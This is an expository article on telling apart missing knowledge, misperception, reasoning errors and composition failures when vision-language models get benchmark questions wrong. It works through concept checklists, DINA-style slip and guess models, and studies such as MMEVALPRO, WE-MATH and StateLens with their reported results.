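Labeling errors by hand is slow, so researchers may want a model to do it. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well that works. It uses questions with images from MMMU and four other benchmarks. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a chain of reasoning with one deliberate error in perception, knowledge, question comprehension or reasoning. Twelve VLMs then had to name the type of error.

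Clear examples were difficult to produce. Experts reviewed 10,000 chains and discarded any that were incoherent, had the wrong label or could fit more than one type. The first round left 3,929, and 1,997 remained after two more rounds and a quality check. On a trial sample of 300, the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.796. Natural errors should be harder to classify because several mistakes can occur together and nobody knows the intended label.

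Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 66.65%, while human experts scored between 76% and 90%. Random guessing gave 23%. Answering "knowledge" every time would have beaten three of the twelve models, because 44% of the errors have that label. When models could also answer that there was no error, Gemini's score fell to 61.39% and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 39.46% to 18.13%. Every chain contained an error, so the test doesn't measure how often models would find fault with correct reasoning.

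Labeling mistakes can distort the overall proportions of error types as well as individual cases. Suppose that 80 of 100 errors are perceptual and 20 are in reasoning, and that a labeler classifies two-thirds of each type correctly. It would report 60 perceptual errors and 40 reasoning errors, twice the actual number of reasoning errors.

The knowledge label in Shi and colleagues' scheme also doesn't match what a checklist measures. It covers both using a wrong fact and misapplying a known formula. A model that uses the wrong voltage in the formula for power would get this label even if it passes a concept question on the formula alone.

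However, an accurate label for the type of error is useful. On a sample of 200 questions, Gemini answered 82.5% correctly when given the faulty reasoning, 84.0% when also given the location of the wrong step, and 90.5% when given the type of error instead of the step. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern, with 80.5%, 82.0% and 89.5%.

Models are worse at diagnosing errors on questions they can't answer. Gemini correctly answered 85.5% of a sample of questions for which it had identified the error type, and 74.5% of a sample for which it hadn't. Combined with its overall score for identifying error types, these figures imply that it identifies the type for about 70% of the questions it can answer but only about 53% of those it can't. A model asked to explain its own wrong answers would mostly be diagnosing errors on questions it can't answer.

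## Matching each wrong answer to its concept questions

A model's average scores don't show how often it lacked a concept on the questions it got wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 benchmark questions, a model passes the full checklist for 60 and answers 60 incorrectly. Only 40 checklists are incomplete, so the model must pass the full checklist for at least 20 of the questions it gets wrong, and it could do so for all 60. Missing concepts might play a part in as many as 40 of the 60 wrong answers, or in none.

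In general, if the share of complete checklists is a and the share of wrong answers is b, the share of questions with both lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

This range is narrow only if one of the shares is close to 0% or 100%, which is roughly the case on VisualPuzzles. If a model passes 90% of its checklists there and, like GPT-4o, gets 59% of the puzzles wrong, missing concepts could explain at most 10 of every 59 failures, or 17%, even if every incomplete checklist belonged to a wrong answer. Averages are enough to show that missing knowledge isn't such a model's main problem, but they aren't enough on MMMU, where models miss many more concepts. Correlations across models don't help either, because they compare models, not questions.

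The solution is to record, for each benchmark question, whether the model answered it correctly and which of its concept questions the model passed.

### What each combination can mean

Each benchmark question then falls into one of four groups:

| | Model missed at least one concept | Model passed every concept question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer wrong | Possibly missing knowledge | Perception, reasoning or composition, or a gap in the checklist |
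| Answer right | Luck, another route to the answer, an unnecessary concept or a grading error | Probably a real solution, possibly luck |

When a model answers a question wrong and also fails one of its concept questions, that suggests missing knowledge but doesn't prove it. In the trial balance question, GPT-4V misread a figure and answered $19,600, which is 6,000 + 21,600 − 8,000. It did subtract the $8,000 in dividends, so the misreading would explain the whole error even if the model had also failed the concept question about dividends. If it had failed that question and answered $25,800, the result of leaving dividends out, the case for missing knowledge would be much stronger.

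It helps to work out in advance which wrong answer each missing concept would produce. This only works if the tester can see the number the model reached, not just the letter of the option it chose.

When the model gets the answer wrong but passes every concept question, missing knowledge is a weak explanation, provided the list is complete and tests whether the model can use the concepts. The same pattern occurs outside vision. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) studies AI agents that search for information to answer questions. Its "Knowledge Forget" test checks for facts that a model states correctly when asked about them in isolation but fails to apply in the full task.

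Right answers that the model gives despite missing a concept are easy to overlook because nobody needs to explain them, but they show how often the model manages without a concept it supposedly needs. In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026), Qwen-max scored zero on tasks that required recognizing chemical symbols, but still correctly answered some of the harder tasks that build on them. The paper attributes this to patterns memorized in training. That may be correct, but a score of exactly zero could also mean that the model misunderstood what the recognition tasks required.

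### A worked case

Suppose a model answers 200 benchmark questions with these results:

| | Missed a concept | Passed every concept question | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Right | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Total | 95 | 105 | 200 |

The model was missing at least one concept in 70 of the 120 failures (58%). Missing concepts probably didn't cause all 70, because the model also gets many questions wrong when it has every concept.

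A better method is to compare failure rates. The model fails 70 of the 95 questions with a missed concept (74%) and 50 of the 105 without one (48%). If the two groups are otherwise equally hard, the model would have failed about 48% of the 95 questions, or 45, even if it knew all the concepts. Missing concepts would then account for the other 25 failures, or 21% of all 120 failures.

The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to teach the model more facts. Supplying every missing concept would raise accuracy from 40% to 75% according to the naive reading, but only to about 52% according to the comparison.

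The 21% covers only failures where the model would have answered correctly if it had known the missing concept. In the other 45 cases, the model may lack a concept and also misread the image, so fixing either problem alone wouldn't help. The comparison also doesn't identify which 25 of the 70 failures are due to missing knowledge. Without further evidence, such as a wrong answer that follows from the missing concept, the chance that any one of the 70 is due to missing knowledge is about 35%.

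Chance also affects the estimate. The gap between the two failure rates is 26 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The share of failures due to missing concepts could therefore be between about 10% and 31%.

The assumption that the two groups are equally hard is a bigger problem. Questions with advanced concepts often have complicated images and long solutions too. A long checklist also gives the model more chances to miss something, and usually belongs to a question with more steps. Suppose that half of the 200 questions are harder for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and that the results split like this:

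| | Wrong among questions with a missed concept | Wrong among questions without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier 100 questions | 14 of 30 (47%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Harder 100 questions | 56 of 65 (86%) | 25 of 35 (71%) |

The totals are the same as before, but missed concepts make less difference within each half. At the failure rates in the right-hand column, the model would have failed about 57 of the 95 questions even if it had known all the concepts. Missing concepts then account for only 13 failures, or 11%.

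A tester should therefore compare questions that are from the same subject, have checklists of similar length and, ideally, have images that are about equally hard to read. The tester should not match questions by how many other models fail them, because those models may lack the same concept, and matching would then hide part of the effect the tester wants to measure.

Errors in the checklists usually lower the estimate. If the grader rejects correct definitions, some complete checklists end up in the "missed" column, and the two columns look more alike than they are.

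### Slips and guesses

For tests like this, educational researchers use a model called DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) credits it to Haertel (1984) and to Junker and Sijtsma (2001). DINA assumes that a student needs every skill a question requires, so having three out of four is no better than having none.

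Let αₖ be 1 if the student has skill k and 0 if not. The product of these values over all the skills a question requires, written η, is 1 only for a student who has them all. It is the same all-or-nothing product that defines a complete checklist. The chance of a right answer is then

P(right) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here s is the slip parameter, the chance that a student with all the skills still gets the question wrong. The guess parameter, g, is the chance that a student who lacks at least one skill gets it right. So the formula gives 1 − s for students with all the skills and g for everyone else.

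Both parameters can be read from the table of 200 questions. The slip is 50/105 ≈ 0.48 and the guess is 25/95 ≈ 0.26. With h for the share of complete checklists, they add up to the model's accuracy:

h(1 − s) + (1 − h)g = 0.525 × 0.524 + 0.475 × 0.263 ≈ 0.40

The names "slip" and "guess" fit people better than they fit VLMs. A student's slip is usually a moment of carelessness, but a VLM's slip parameter includes every cause of failure other than a missing concept, and a rate of 0.48 is far too high to be carelessness. "Guess" is also too narrow a name, because in *Position* (2025), a paper on how to define the capabilities of AI systems, the parameter covers right answers that a system reaches through a shortcut as well as by chance.

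If the 200 questions have four options each, blind guessing would give 0.25, so a guess parameter of 0.26 suggests that the model needs the concepts on the lists. A much higher value would suggest that the lists contain unnecessary concepts, or that the model often reaches the right answer another way.

Guessing also hides failures among the questions with complete checklists. The model gets 52% of those right, but if it guesses blindly at the ones it can't solve, it solves only about 37% (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.25 ≈ 0.52). It would then fail to solve about 63% of the questions for which it has every concept, although it answers only 48% of them incorrectly.

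DINA is usually applied to tests that don't measure each skill separately, so researchers infer a student's skills from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They also estimate a slip and a guess for every question, as in *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026), a physics test. This requires many test-takers. With a checklist, the tester measures the skills directly and needs only one model, but the slip and guess are averages over all the questions.

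Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, used DINA in the usual way, fitting it to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 competition mathematics problems. Software grouped the problems by their text into 28 skills, and the models' answers then helped correct which skills each problem required. The average guess was 0.15 and the average slip was about 0.5. These are text problems with no answer options, so perceptual errors and lucky picks can't explain either figure.

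The corrections can reveal a concept missing from a checklist. One problem asks for the smallest distance between the origin and a curve, and its list of required skills at first contained only the range of functions. The models' answers indicated that the problem also required solving equations, and its solution includes that step. Anyone with checklist results from many models could look for gaps in the same way.

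However, skills inferred from benchmark answers are poor evidence of why a model gave those answers. In this study, the models' average estimated mastery had a rank correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy. This supports using the estimates to summarize results, but a model that misread every graph would also appear to lack the skills that the graph questions require. Concept questions avoid this circularity because the model answers them separately.

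In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills required by 9,523 questions from five text benchmarks, merged the results into 100 skills, and estimated how well 3,811 language models had mastered each one. Three engineers reviewed a sample of 780 skill-question pairs, and a majority agreed that the question required the skill in 83.6% of cases. The engineers did not look for skills missing from the lists.

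Arda and colleagues' skill estimates predicted answers to new questions less well than a method that isn't limited to named skills. The skill estimates scored 0.72 and the other method scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Named skills are much easier to interpret, and the skill estimates were also far more stable from one run to the next. But their lower score is a sign that the listed skills don't capture everything that makes a question hard.

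DINA's all-or-nothing rule is also too strict for many questions, since a model with three of four concepts can often rule out some of the options. A more general version, G-DINA, gives partial credit. For a question with two concepts, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = δ₀ + δ₁α₁ + δ₂α₂ + δ₁₂α₁α₂

where δ₀ is the chance with neither concept, δ₁ and δ₂ are what each adds alone, and δ₁₂ is the extra gain from having both. DINA is the special case in which δ₁ and δ₂ are zero. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of another physics test, uses G-DINA because the simpler model is so restrictive.

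A single model gives too few answers to estimate all these values. A simpler test is to split the incomplete checklists by the number of missed concepts. If the model in the worked case failed 40 of the 60 questions with one missed concept (67%) and 30 of the 35 with two or more (86%), the all-or-nothing rule would be too crude.

### One knowledge question per problem

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *MMEVALPRO* from multiple-choice questions in three existing benchmarks, MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista. For each question, annotators added a perception question about the image and a question about the knowledge required, producing 2,138 sets of three questions. At least three graduate students worked on each set, and two independent checkers reviewed it. For the MMMU questions, the students came from the relevant field.

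The main metric is "genuine accuracy", the share of sets in which a model answers all three questions correctly. The "consistency gap" is accuracy on the original questions minus genuine accuracy. "Knowledge consistency" is the share of correctly answered original questions for which the model also answers the knowledge question correctly, and "perception consistency" is the same measure for the perception question.

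These are the results on the MMMU part for GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, and for graduate students:

| | GPT-4o | Graduate students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the original questions | 54.85% | 49.21% |
| Genuine accuracy | 25.08% | 38.10% |
| Consistency gap | 29.77% | 11.11% |
| Accuracy on the knowledge questions | 55.22% | 69.35% |
| Knowledge consistency | 56.54% | 80.66% |
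| Perception consistency | 63.33% | 93.56% |

GPT-4o answered more of the original questions correctly than the students did, but got far fewer complete sets right. Many of its correct answers may not have depended much on the image. When Huang and colleagues withheld the images, GPT-4o still got 46.09% of the original questions right, but its genuine accuracy was 8.71%.

These figures are enough to reconstruct GPT-4o's two-by-two table:

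| | Knowledge question wrong | Knowledge question right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original wrong | 20.9% | 24.2% |
| Original right | 23.8% | 31.0% |

GPT-4o failed 47% of the original questions when it got the knowledge question wrong and 44% when it got the knowledge question right. Comparing those rates attributes only about 3% of its failures to missing knowledge. Naively counting every failure where it also got the knowledge question wrong would attribute 46% (20.9 of every 45.1 failures).

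This doesn't show that knowledge hardly matters on MMMU. With about 330 questions, the margin of error on the difference is around 11 percentage points. The knowledge questions are also noisy measurements, because they are multiple-choice, so a model can guess them, and the prompts asked for an answer without working. One question also can't cover all the concepts in a typical MMMU problem, since Song and colleagues' checklists for that benchmark average almost four.

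Some of the knowledge questions also depend on the image. While solving one original geometry problem, GPT-4o correctly stated that one angle is 90° plus half of another. When the knowledge question offered the same relation as an option, GPT-4o chose a different one. Its working for the perception question shows that it also miscounted the triangles in the figure. GPT-4o had the relation in some form, so a failed check does not always mean that a concept is missing.

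The students' results support the same caution. When they got an original MMMU question right, they also got the knowledge question on its supposed prerequisite right only 81% of the time. In the other cases, some probably took another route or made a careless mistake on the knowledge question. Others may have guessed the original answer, which is quite likely because they got only about half of that set right. On the MathVista part, where they scored 92% and had less need to guess, their knowledge consistency was 96%.

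The students' sample also appears to be small. The published percentages fit about 63 MMMU questions, of which the students solved 31. If so, 81% means 25 out of 31, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 91%. Testing checklists on people is still a good idea. If specialists who solve a benchmark question often fail one of its concept questions, the concept question is probably unnecessary, unclear or badly graded.

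### One sub-problem per step

Qiao and colleagues' WE-MATH benchmark splits each problem into one sub-problem per concept, so it tests every step of a solution instead of one piece of knowledge. Three experts labeled the concepts, and a problem stayed in the benchmark only if at least two agreed. Each sub-problem includes the answers to the earlier ones, usually drawn into the image. For example, if a problem gave the perimeter of a square and asked for its area, the first sub-problem would ask for the length of a side, and the second would show that length and ask for the area. The last sub-problem is always the original question with the earlier answers filled in.

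The four possible results match the four groups in the two-by-two table. Qiao and colleagues label wrong answers "insufficient knowledge" or "inadequate generalization". They label a right answer "complete mastery" if the model solved every sub-problem and "rote memorization" if it failed at least one. The first four columns of numbers below are their counts for 525 multi-step problems. The last two show the results of applying the naive reading and the comparison of failure rates to those counts.

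| Model | Wrong, failed a sub-problem | Wrong, solved all | Right, failed a sub-problem | Right, solved all | Naive share | Share after comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 164 | 80 | 96 | 185 | 67% | 35% |
| GPT-4V | 209 | 76 | 115 | 125 | 73% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 225 | 59 | 132 | 109 | 79% | 35% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-110B | 264 | 76 | 122 | 63 | 78% | 16% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 411 | 13 | 90 | 11 | 97% | 33% |

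After the comparison, missing knowledge explains about a third of the failures of the smallest model, LLaVA-1.6-7B. This estimate is rough because the model solved all the sub-problems of only 24 problems. Still, the share from the naive reading, nearly all of the failures, is clearly too high.

Even the shares in the last column probably overstate the role of knowledge. The last sub-problem has the same question as the whole problem, so a model that misreads the figure will often fail both.

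Qiao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's main difficulty has shifted from insufficient knowledge to inadequate generalization. This is hard to reconcile with their counts of 164 failures from insufficient knowledge and 80 from inadequate generalization. GPT-4o does have the most "inadequate generalization" failures of the 17 models, but mainly because a failure gets that label only if the model solved all the sub-problems, which GPT-4o does more often. When it solves them all, it fails the whole problem only 30% of the time, the lowest rate of any model.

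The results also don't fully support the label "rote memorization." GPT-4o got the whole problem right in 96 of the 260 cases in which it failed a sub-problem. That gives a guess parameter of 0.37, above the roughly one-in-four rate for blind guessing, so some of these answers involve more than luck. But the model might have memorized the problem, found another solution, or made a one-off mistake on the sub-problem.

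To allow for one-off mistakes, Qiao and colleagues also report a looser version, in which a right answer counts as rote memorization only if the model fails every sub-problem. This reduces GPT-4o's 96 cases of rote memorization to three and moves the other 93 to complete mastery. But the looser rule applies only to right answers, so a wrong answer with a single failed sub-problem still counts as insufficient knowledge. Failure rates calculated from the looser counts would make GPT-4o seem to fail 164 of 167 problems when it lacks the knowledge and 80 of 358 when it has it. The share of failures due to missing knowledge would rise from 35% to 52%, though the model's answers would be the same. Any tolerance for isolated mistakes has to apply to both right and wrong answers.

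Another result casts doubt on the formula that multiplies the chances of solving each sub-problem. GPT-4o solved 72.84% of the sub-problems and 43.64% of the three-step problems. If the steps were independent and equally hard, it would solve only about 39% of the three-step problems (0.7284³), even with perfect reasoning. It probably did better because a model that can solve one step of a problem is more likely to solve the others, and because it can reach some answers without solving every step.

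When Qiao and colleagues gave models descriptions of the relevant concepts, with hints drawn from questions that test them, "insufficient knowledge" failures fell but "inadequate generalization" failures stayed about the same. That total could stay the same even if the descriptions fixed some generalization failures, because other problems could move into the category. With the descriptions, a model might solve a sub-problem it had failed before but still get the whole problem wrong. Tracking each problem before and after would show whether this happened.

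### Later uses

Researchers still use WE-MATH, but not always for diagnosis. *VAPOR* (2026), which presents a method for improving visual reasoning, reports only the share of correct answers on the benchmark's 1,740 test questions. That figure combines the 525 multi-step problems with their 1,215 sub-problems and loses the link between them. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), however, uses the benchmark's official metric. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026), which studies models that improve without labeled data, describes all four categories and uses the full set of 6,500 problems.

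GPT-4o's 2024 results work out to about 67%. *DeepVision-103K* (2026), which introduces a training dataset, reports 85.11% for a model with 8 billion parameters on the same kinds of question, a considerable rise if both figures are plain accuracy. As models improve, there are fewer wrong answers to classify, so each cell in the top row of the table becomes less precise.

*We-Math 2.0* (2025) expands the list of concepts from 67 to 491, with 1,819 underlying principles, and covers mathematics from primary school to university. GPT-4o labeled each solution step with the concept it uses. These labels make it much easier to find out which concepts a problem requires, but they don't show whether a model has those concepts. Filling in the two-by-two table still requires asking the model a separate question about each concept and recording the result with its answer to the whole problem.

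## Separating failures of seeing and combining from failures of reasoning

A text-only checklist groups together all the errors that missing knowledge doesn't explain. It is easy to attribute them all to "reasoning", as Song and colleagues did with VisualPuzzles.

*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of how misleading that can be. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small VLM, 1,077 simple questions about charts, such as what two bars add up to, and it got 370 wrong. The questions need no concepts beyond addition, subtraction and comparison, so a knowledge checklist would probably find nothing missing and leave all 370 errors in the remainder. But when they gave the model the correct numbers as text, it solved all but five of the 370.

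Two more tests can separate the remaining failures. In the first, the model sees the image and the question but only has to report the visual facts that the answer depends on. For the circuit question, these are the battery's voltage, the three resistances and how the wires connect the components. In the second, the tester replaces the image with a correct description and asks the original question again.

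Suppose a model answers the circuit question incorrectly. If it misreads the 4-ohm resistor as 1 ohm but gets the correct 12 watts from the written description, the problem is probably perception. If it reports every fact correctly but gets 108 watts from the description, the problem is reasoning or knowledge. If it reports every fact correctly and also gets 12 watts from the description, the error is a composition failure. MMEVALPRO has only one perception question per problem, and WE-MATH's sub-problems mix seeing with solving, so neither can show that a model saw everything a question depends on.

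### How StateLens works

Wang and colleagues call their method StateLens. It relies on what they call the task state, which is visual information sufficient to answer the question, in a form that software can check exactly. If the question asks for the sum of two bars with values of 37 and 52, the task state is the pair (37, 52). In symbols,

y* = φ(q, z*)

where q is the question, z* is the task state, φ is the operation that the question calls for, and y* is the correct answer, here 37 + 52 = 89.

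Wang and colleagues chose the visual facts first and then created questions that needed them, reversing the usual practice of writing a question and then working out which facts it needs. They took charts from ChartQA, an existing benchmark that includes the data behind its charts, and chose two values on each chart that two separate records agreed on. They then used software to write three questions about each pair, asking which value is larger, how much they differ and what they add up to.

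Each model takes three tests on every question:

- **Extract:** The model sees the image and the question, and reports the two values without answering.
- **Solve:** The model gets the question and the correct values, but no image.
- **Direct:** The model sees the image and the question, and answers without reporting the values.

Let Eᵢ, Sᵢ and Dᵢ be 1 if the model passes the respective test on question i and 0 if it fails. A composition failure is a question with Eᵢ = Sᵢ = 1 and Dᵢ = 0. Wang and colleagues report two measures:

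composition failure share = composition failures / all Direct errors

composition failure rate = composition failures / questions with Eᵢ = Sᵢ = 1

The share is the fraction of a model's errors that are composition failures, while the rate is how often the model fails a question when it can handle both parts.

| Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Composition failure share | Composition failure rate |
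| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1% | 86.8% | 63.5% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 99.5% | 65.6% | 72.4% | 28.4% |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5% | 94.3% | 58.0% | 65.5% | 38.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3% | 97.6% | 66.6% | 75.6% | 28.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2% | 98.1% | 61.6% | 56.5% | 28.8% |

For four of the five models, most errors on these charts are composition failures. Average accuracies alone could not have shown this. Qwen2.5-VL's three average accuracies, for example, are consistent with composition failures on anywhere from 4.4% to 36.5% of all questions, and the actual figure was 14.7%.

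The share and the rate can differ widely. Wang and colleagues also tested Molmo on CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. Molmo failed 57.7% of the questions whose parts it could handle, but these failures made up only 17.7% of its errors. It miscounted the shapes so often that it passed Extract on only 20.9% of the questions.

Doing the two steps separately avoids most of the chart errors. When Wang and colleagues passed each model's own Extract answer to its Solve test, accuracy rose by 11.6 to 25 points over Direct. Qwen3.5 went from 65.6% to 90.6% without any training.

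### The compositionality gap

The idea of a composition failure comes from research on text. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2023) showed that language models can answer every part of a question correctly on its own and still get the whole question wrong. For example, a model might correctly answer who composed an opera and when that person was born, but give the wrong year when asked for the birth year of the opera's composer. The composition failure rate applies this idea to images.

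Sub-questions about text usually have short answers that are easy to check. For an image, the tester also has to establish that the model saw everything relevant, and a free-form description is hard to score. The task state solves this problem only when someone can list the relevant facts exactly.

### The effect of writing things down

The high shares in the table depend partly on the Direct test's ban on written working, which means the model has to add two values without writing down either one. In a second set of questions, Qwen3.5 wrote brief calculations on the arithmetic and table lookup questions despite the instructions. It had no composition failures on the 218 of these whose parts it could handle. But on questions about which of three groups of objects had the middle count, it failed 47 of the 62 whose parts it could handle.

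Wang and colleagues also tested 443 human-written ChartQA questions and let the models show their working. Composition failures made up 23.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors (20 of 87) and 13.3% of Molmo's (11 of 83). These figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 40.2–75.6% on the generated questions. They may be too low, though, because Extract was much stricter than the questions. Molmo passed Extract on only 120 questions but answered 360 correctly, so it got at least 240 right without reporting every fact that Extract required.

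To find out what repairs composition failures, Wang and colleagues trained each model on about 10,000 similar chart questions, leaving its visual component unchanged. Training on the answers alone repaired 58.5% to 82.5% of the composition failures on charts. Training the models to write the visual facts before the answer repaired 90.2% to 99.6% of the failures across the charts and the second set of questions.

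Qwen3.5 scored 95.0% on the charts when it learned to write the facts before the answer, compared with 88.5% when it learned to write them afterward and 88.0% when it was trained on answers alone. Learning to write out the calculation as well made little difference on the charts but helped with multi-step arithmetic, where Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.5% with the calculation and 68.4% with only the facts. Many composition failures may therefore occur because models have to hold intermediate results without writing them down.

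Simply telling a model to write down what it sees is less reliable. On the original ChartQA questions, prompting Qwen3.5 to state the relevant observations before answering corrected 131 wrong answers but made 513 right answers wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a selector to choose between the answers given with and without the prompt whenever they differed, which raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.4%.

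### Seeing a change and ignoring it

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, tested whether a model's answer changes when what it sees changes. They used pairs of images in which one is an edited version of the other, and asked the same question about both. Separately, they had the model draw a box around every instance of the object in question. Their measure, USE, is the share of pairs with different answers among the pairs for which the model's boxes differ:

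USE = P(the answers differ | the boxes differ)

An answer that comes only from general knowledge will be the same for both images, because the question is the same. The measure needs no answer key for these pairs.

Ding and colleagues took some pairs from BEAF, where the edit removes an object from a photograph, and others from VLMs-are-Biased, where the edit changes a familiar count, such as by giving an animal an extra leg.

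| | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USE when an object disappears | 92.2% | 78.0% |
| USE when a familiar count changes | 10.9% | 24.6% |
| The same, with the model's boxes supplied before the question | 60.9% | 62.3% |

In one case, Qwen's boxes around a pig's legs matched the edit, but its answer stayed the same. This was typical, as Ding and colleagues found that Qwen's answer changed in only 6.3% of pairs with correct boxes on both images.

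Supplying the boxes helps only if they are correct. Supplying them along with more detailed images raised Qwen's accuracy on the edited pictures from 8.1% to 29.8%. InternVL's boxes were usually wrong, and its accuracy fell from 10.5% to 7.2%.

Ding and colleagues also replaced the image with a written description, which let them sort the answers into five groups. A right answer is "genuine" if the boxes were right and "right without seeing" if they were wrong. A wrong answer is a "see error" if the boxes were wrong. If the boxes were right, it is a "think error" when the model also failed from the description and "seen, not used" when the model succeeded from the description. Even on the edited pictures, which were chosen to conflict with general knowledge, 69.3% of Qwen's answers were see errors and 26.5% were "seen, not used".

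The box test probably exaggerates failures to see, however. InternVL drew correct boxes for only 0.5% of the questions on V*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs. But it answered 52.9% of the questions correctly with the image and 35.1% without it, so it was getting useful information from images where it could not place a box correctly.

The best support for these tests is that they help predict which remedy works. One remedy Ding and colleagues tried was more image detail, and the other was step-by-step reasoning with a vote among five answers.

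| Questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had trouble with | No remedy | More image detail | Step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V*, where its boxes were wrong | 49.0% | 77.6% | 48.3% |
| MathVerse geometry, where it failed from the description | 32.3% | 34.1% | 68.2% |

Neither remedy helped much on the edited pictures. This is stronger evidence than a label based on a model's written explanation, because the diagnosis leads to a prediction that could have failed.

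### Knowledge in place of seeing

General knowledge can also hide a failure to see. According to Ding and colleagues, the 2024 paper *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* found that models answer many MMMU questions without any image. GPT-4o did the same in MMEVALPRO.

Removing the image to test whether a model answers from memory can give the wrong result. When Ding and colleagues replaced the edited pictures with a grey rectangle, 94.6% of Qwen's answers changed, which suggests that the model relied heavily on the image. But it gave the familiar count for 75.9% of the edited pictures and only 16.6% of the time with no image. The model apparently recognizes a pig and recalls how many legs pigs have, without using the legs in the picture.

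This means a concept can cause an error as well as prevent one. A model that had never learned how many legs a pig has would have to count them. A knowledge checklist treats knowing the number only as an advantage. On an ordinary picture of a pig, a model that knows it would get credit for an answer that doesn't depend on counting.

Questions about visual facts have the same weakness if general knowledge can answer them. "How many legs does the animal have?" is a poor test of seeing unless the picture is unusual. "What voltage is written next to the battery?" is better because the value could be almost anything.

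### Why studies disagree about the main cause

Three other projects use similar tests on harder material, and they point to different causes.

*Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on physics and geometry problems under five conditions: the question alone, the question with its image, and the question with one of three captions in place of the image. The model wrote the first caption without seeing the question and the second after seeing it. People wrote the third. The table gives the five models' average accuracy in three of these conditions.

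| Benchmark | Question alone | With image | With human caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhysReason | 28.6% | 28.7% | 39.0% |
| PhysUniBench | 33.9% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| SeePhys | 22.9% | 26.9% | 31.6% |
| Geometry3K | 13.1% | 46.9% | 73.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.9% | 32.1% | 32.4% |

Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that perception is the primary bottleneck. That fits the Geometry3K results, but on three of the other benchmarks human captions raised scores by less than five points. Most of the gain on PhysReason came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score rose from 33.2% to 72.2%.

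Even the gain on Geometry3K may not be due to better perception alone, because the human captions include a section explaining the relevant principles. For a problem about the exterior angles of a polygon, the caption gives both the missing concept, that the angles add up to 360°, and the plan, which is to set up an equation and solve for x. The same caption describes the shape as a hexagon but lists seven exterior angles, so human descriptions need checking too.

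Jaiswal and colleagues also treat an incorrect explanation of the principles behind a diagram as a type of perception error. Under a knowledge checklist, many of those errors would count as missing knowledge.

*What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (Chung, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) controlled the descriptions much more tightly. Its benchmark, MathLens, has 926 geometry problems, each based on a list of facts in formal notation. Software used each list to draw a new diagram, write an equivalent text and make a two-choice question about every fact, such as which of two angles measures 50 degrees. Each problem has about seven of these questions. If a model answers all of them correctly and solves the problem from the text but not from the diagram, the error is a composition failure, which Chung and colleagues call "multimodal-specific".

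They compared models before and after various kinds of training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, reduced both perception and reasoning errors, and a growing share of the remaining errors was multimodal-specific. Some of that shift follows from the definition, since an error gets this label only if the model passes the other tests. The two-choice format may also contribute, because a model that can't see one of the facts still has a 50% chance of guessing it correctly, and its failure would then look like a composition failure.

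Chung and colleagues also found that training on text alone improved models' answers to the visual questions. Responses that had become correct after training contained more phrases such as "Wait", a sign that the model was rechecking its first impression. Reading a diagram seems to involve some reasoning, so a test of seeing can't completely exclude it.

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested more capable models on puzzles like those in IQ tests. For 209 of the 1,391 puzzles, each model described the picture and then solved the puzzle in the same response. GPT-5.2 compared each description with a human-checked one that did not reveal the puzzle's rule. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

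| Model | Descriptions judged correct | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 12.0% | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2% | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 92.3% | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

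Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues emphasize that even the strongest models get 9–12% of the puzzles wrong after describing them correctly. The last column is at least as important. A faulty description made a wrong answer much more likely for the three older models but made almost no difference for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. These two models probably see details that they leave out of their descriptions. Some descriptions judged faulty may also have been fine, because people disagreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on about 13 of Claude's 209 descriptions. Either way, a free-form description is a poor test of what these two models see.

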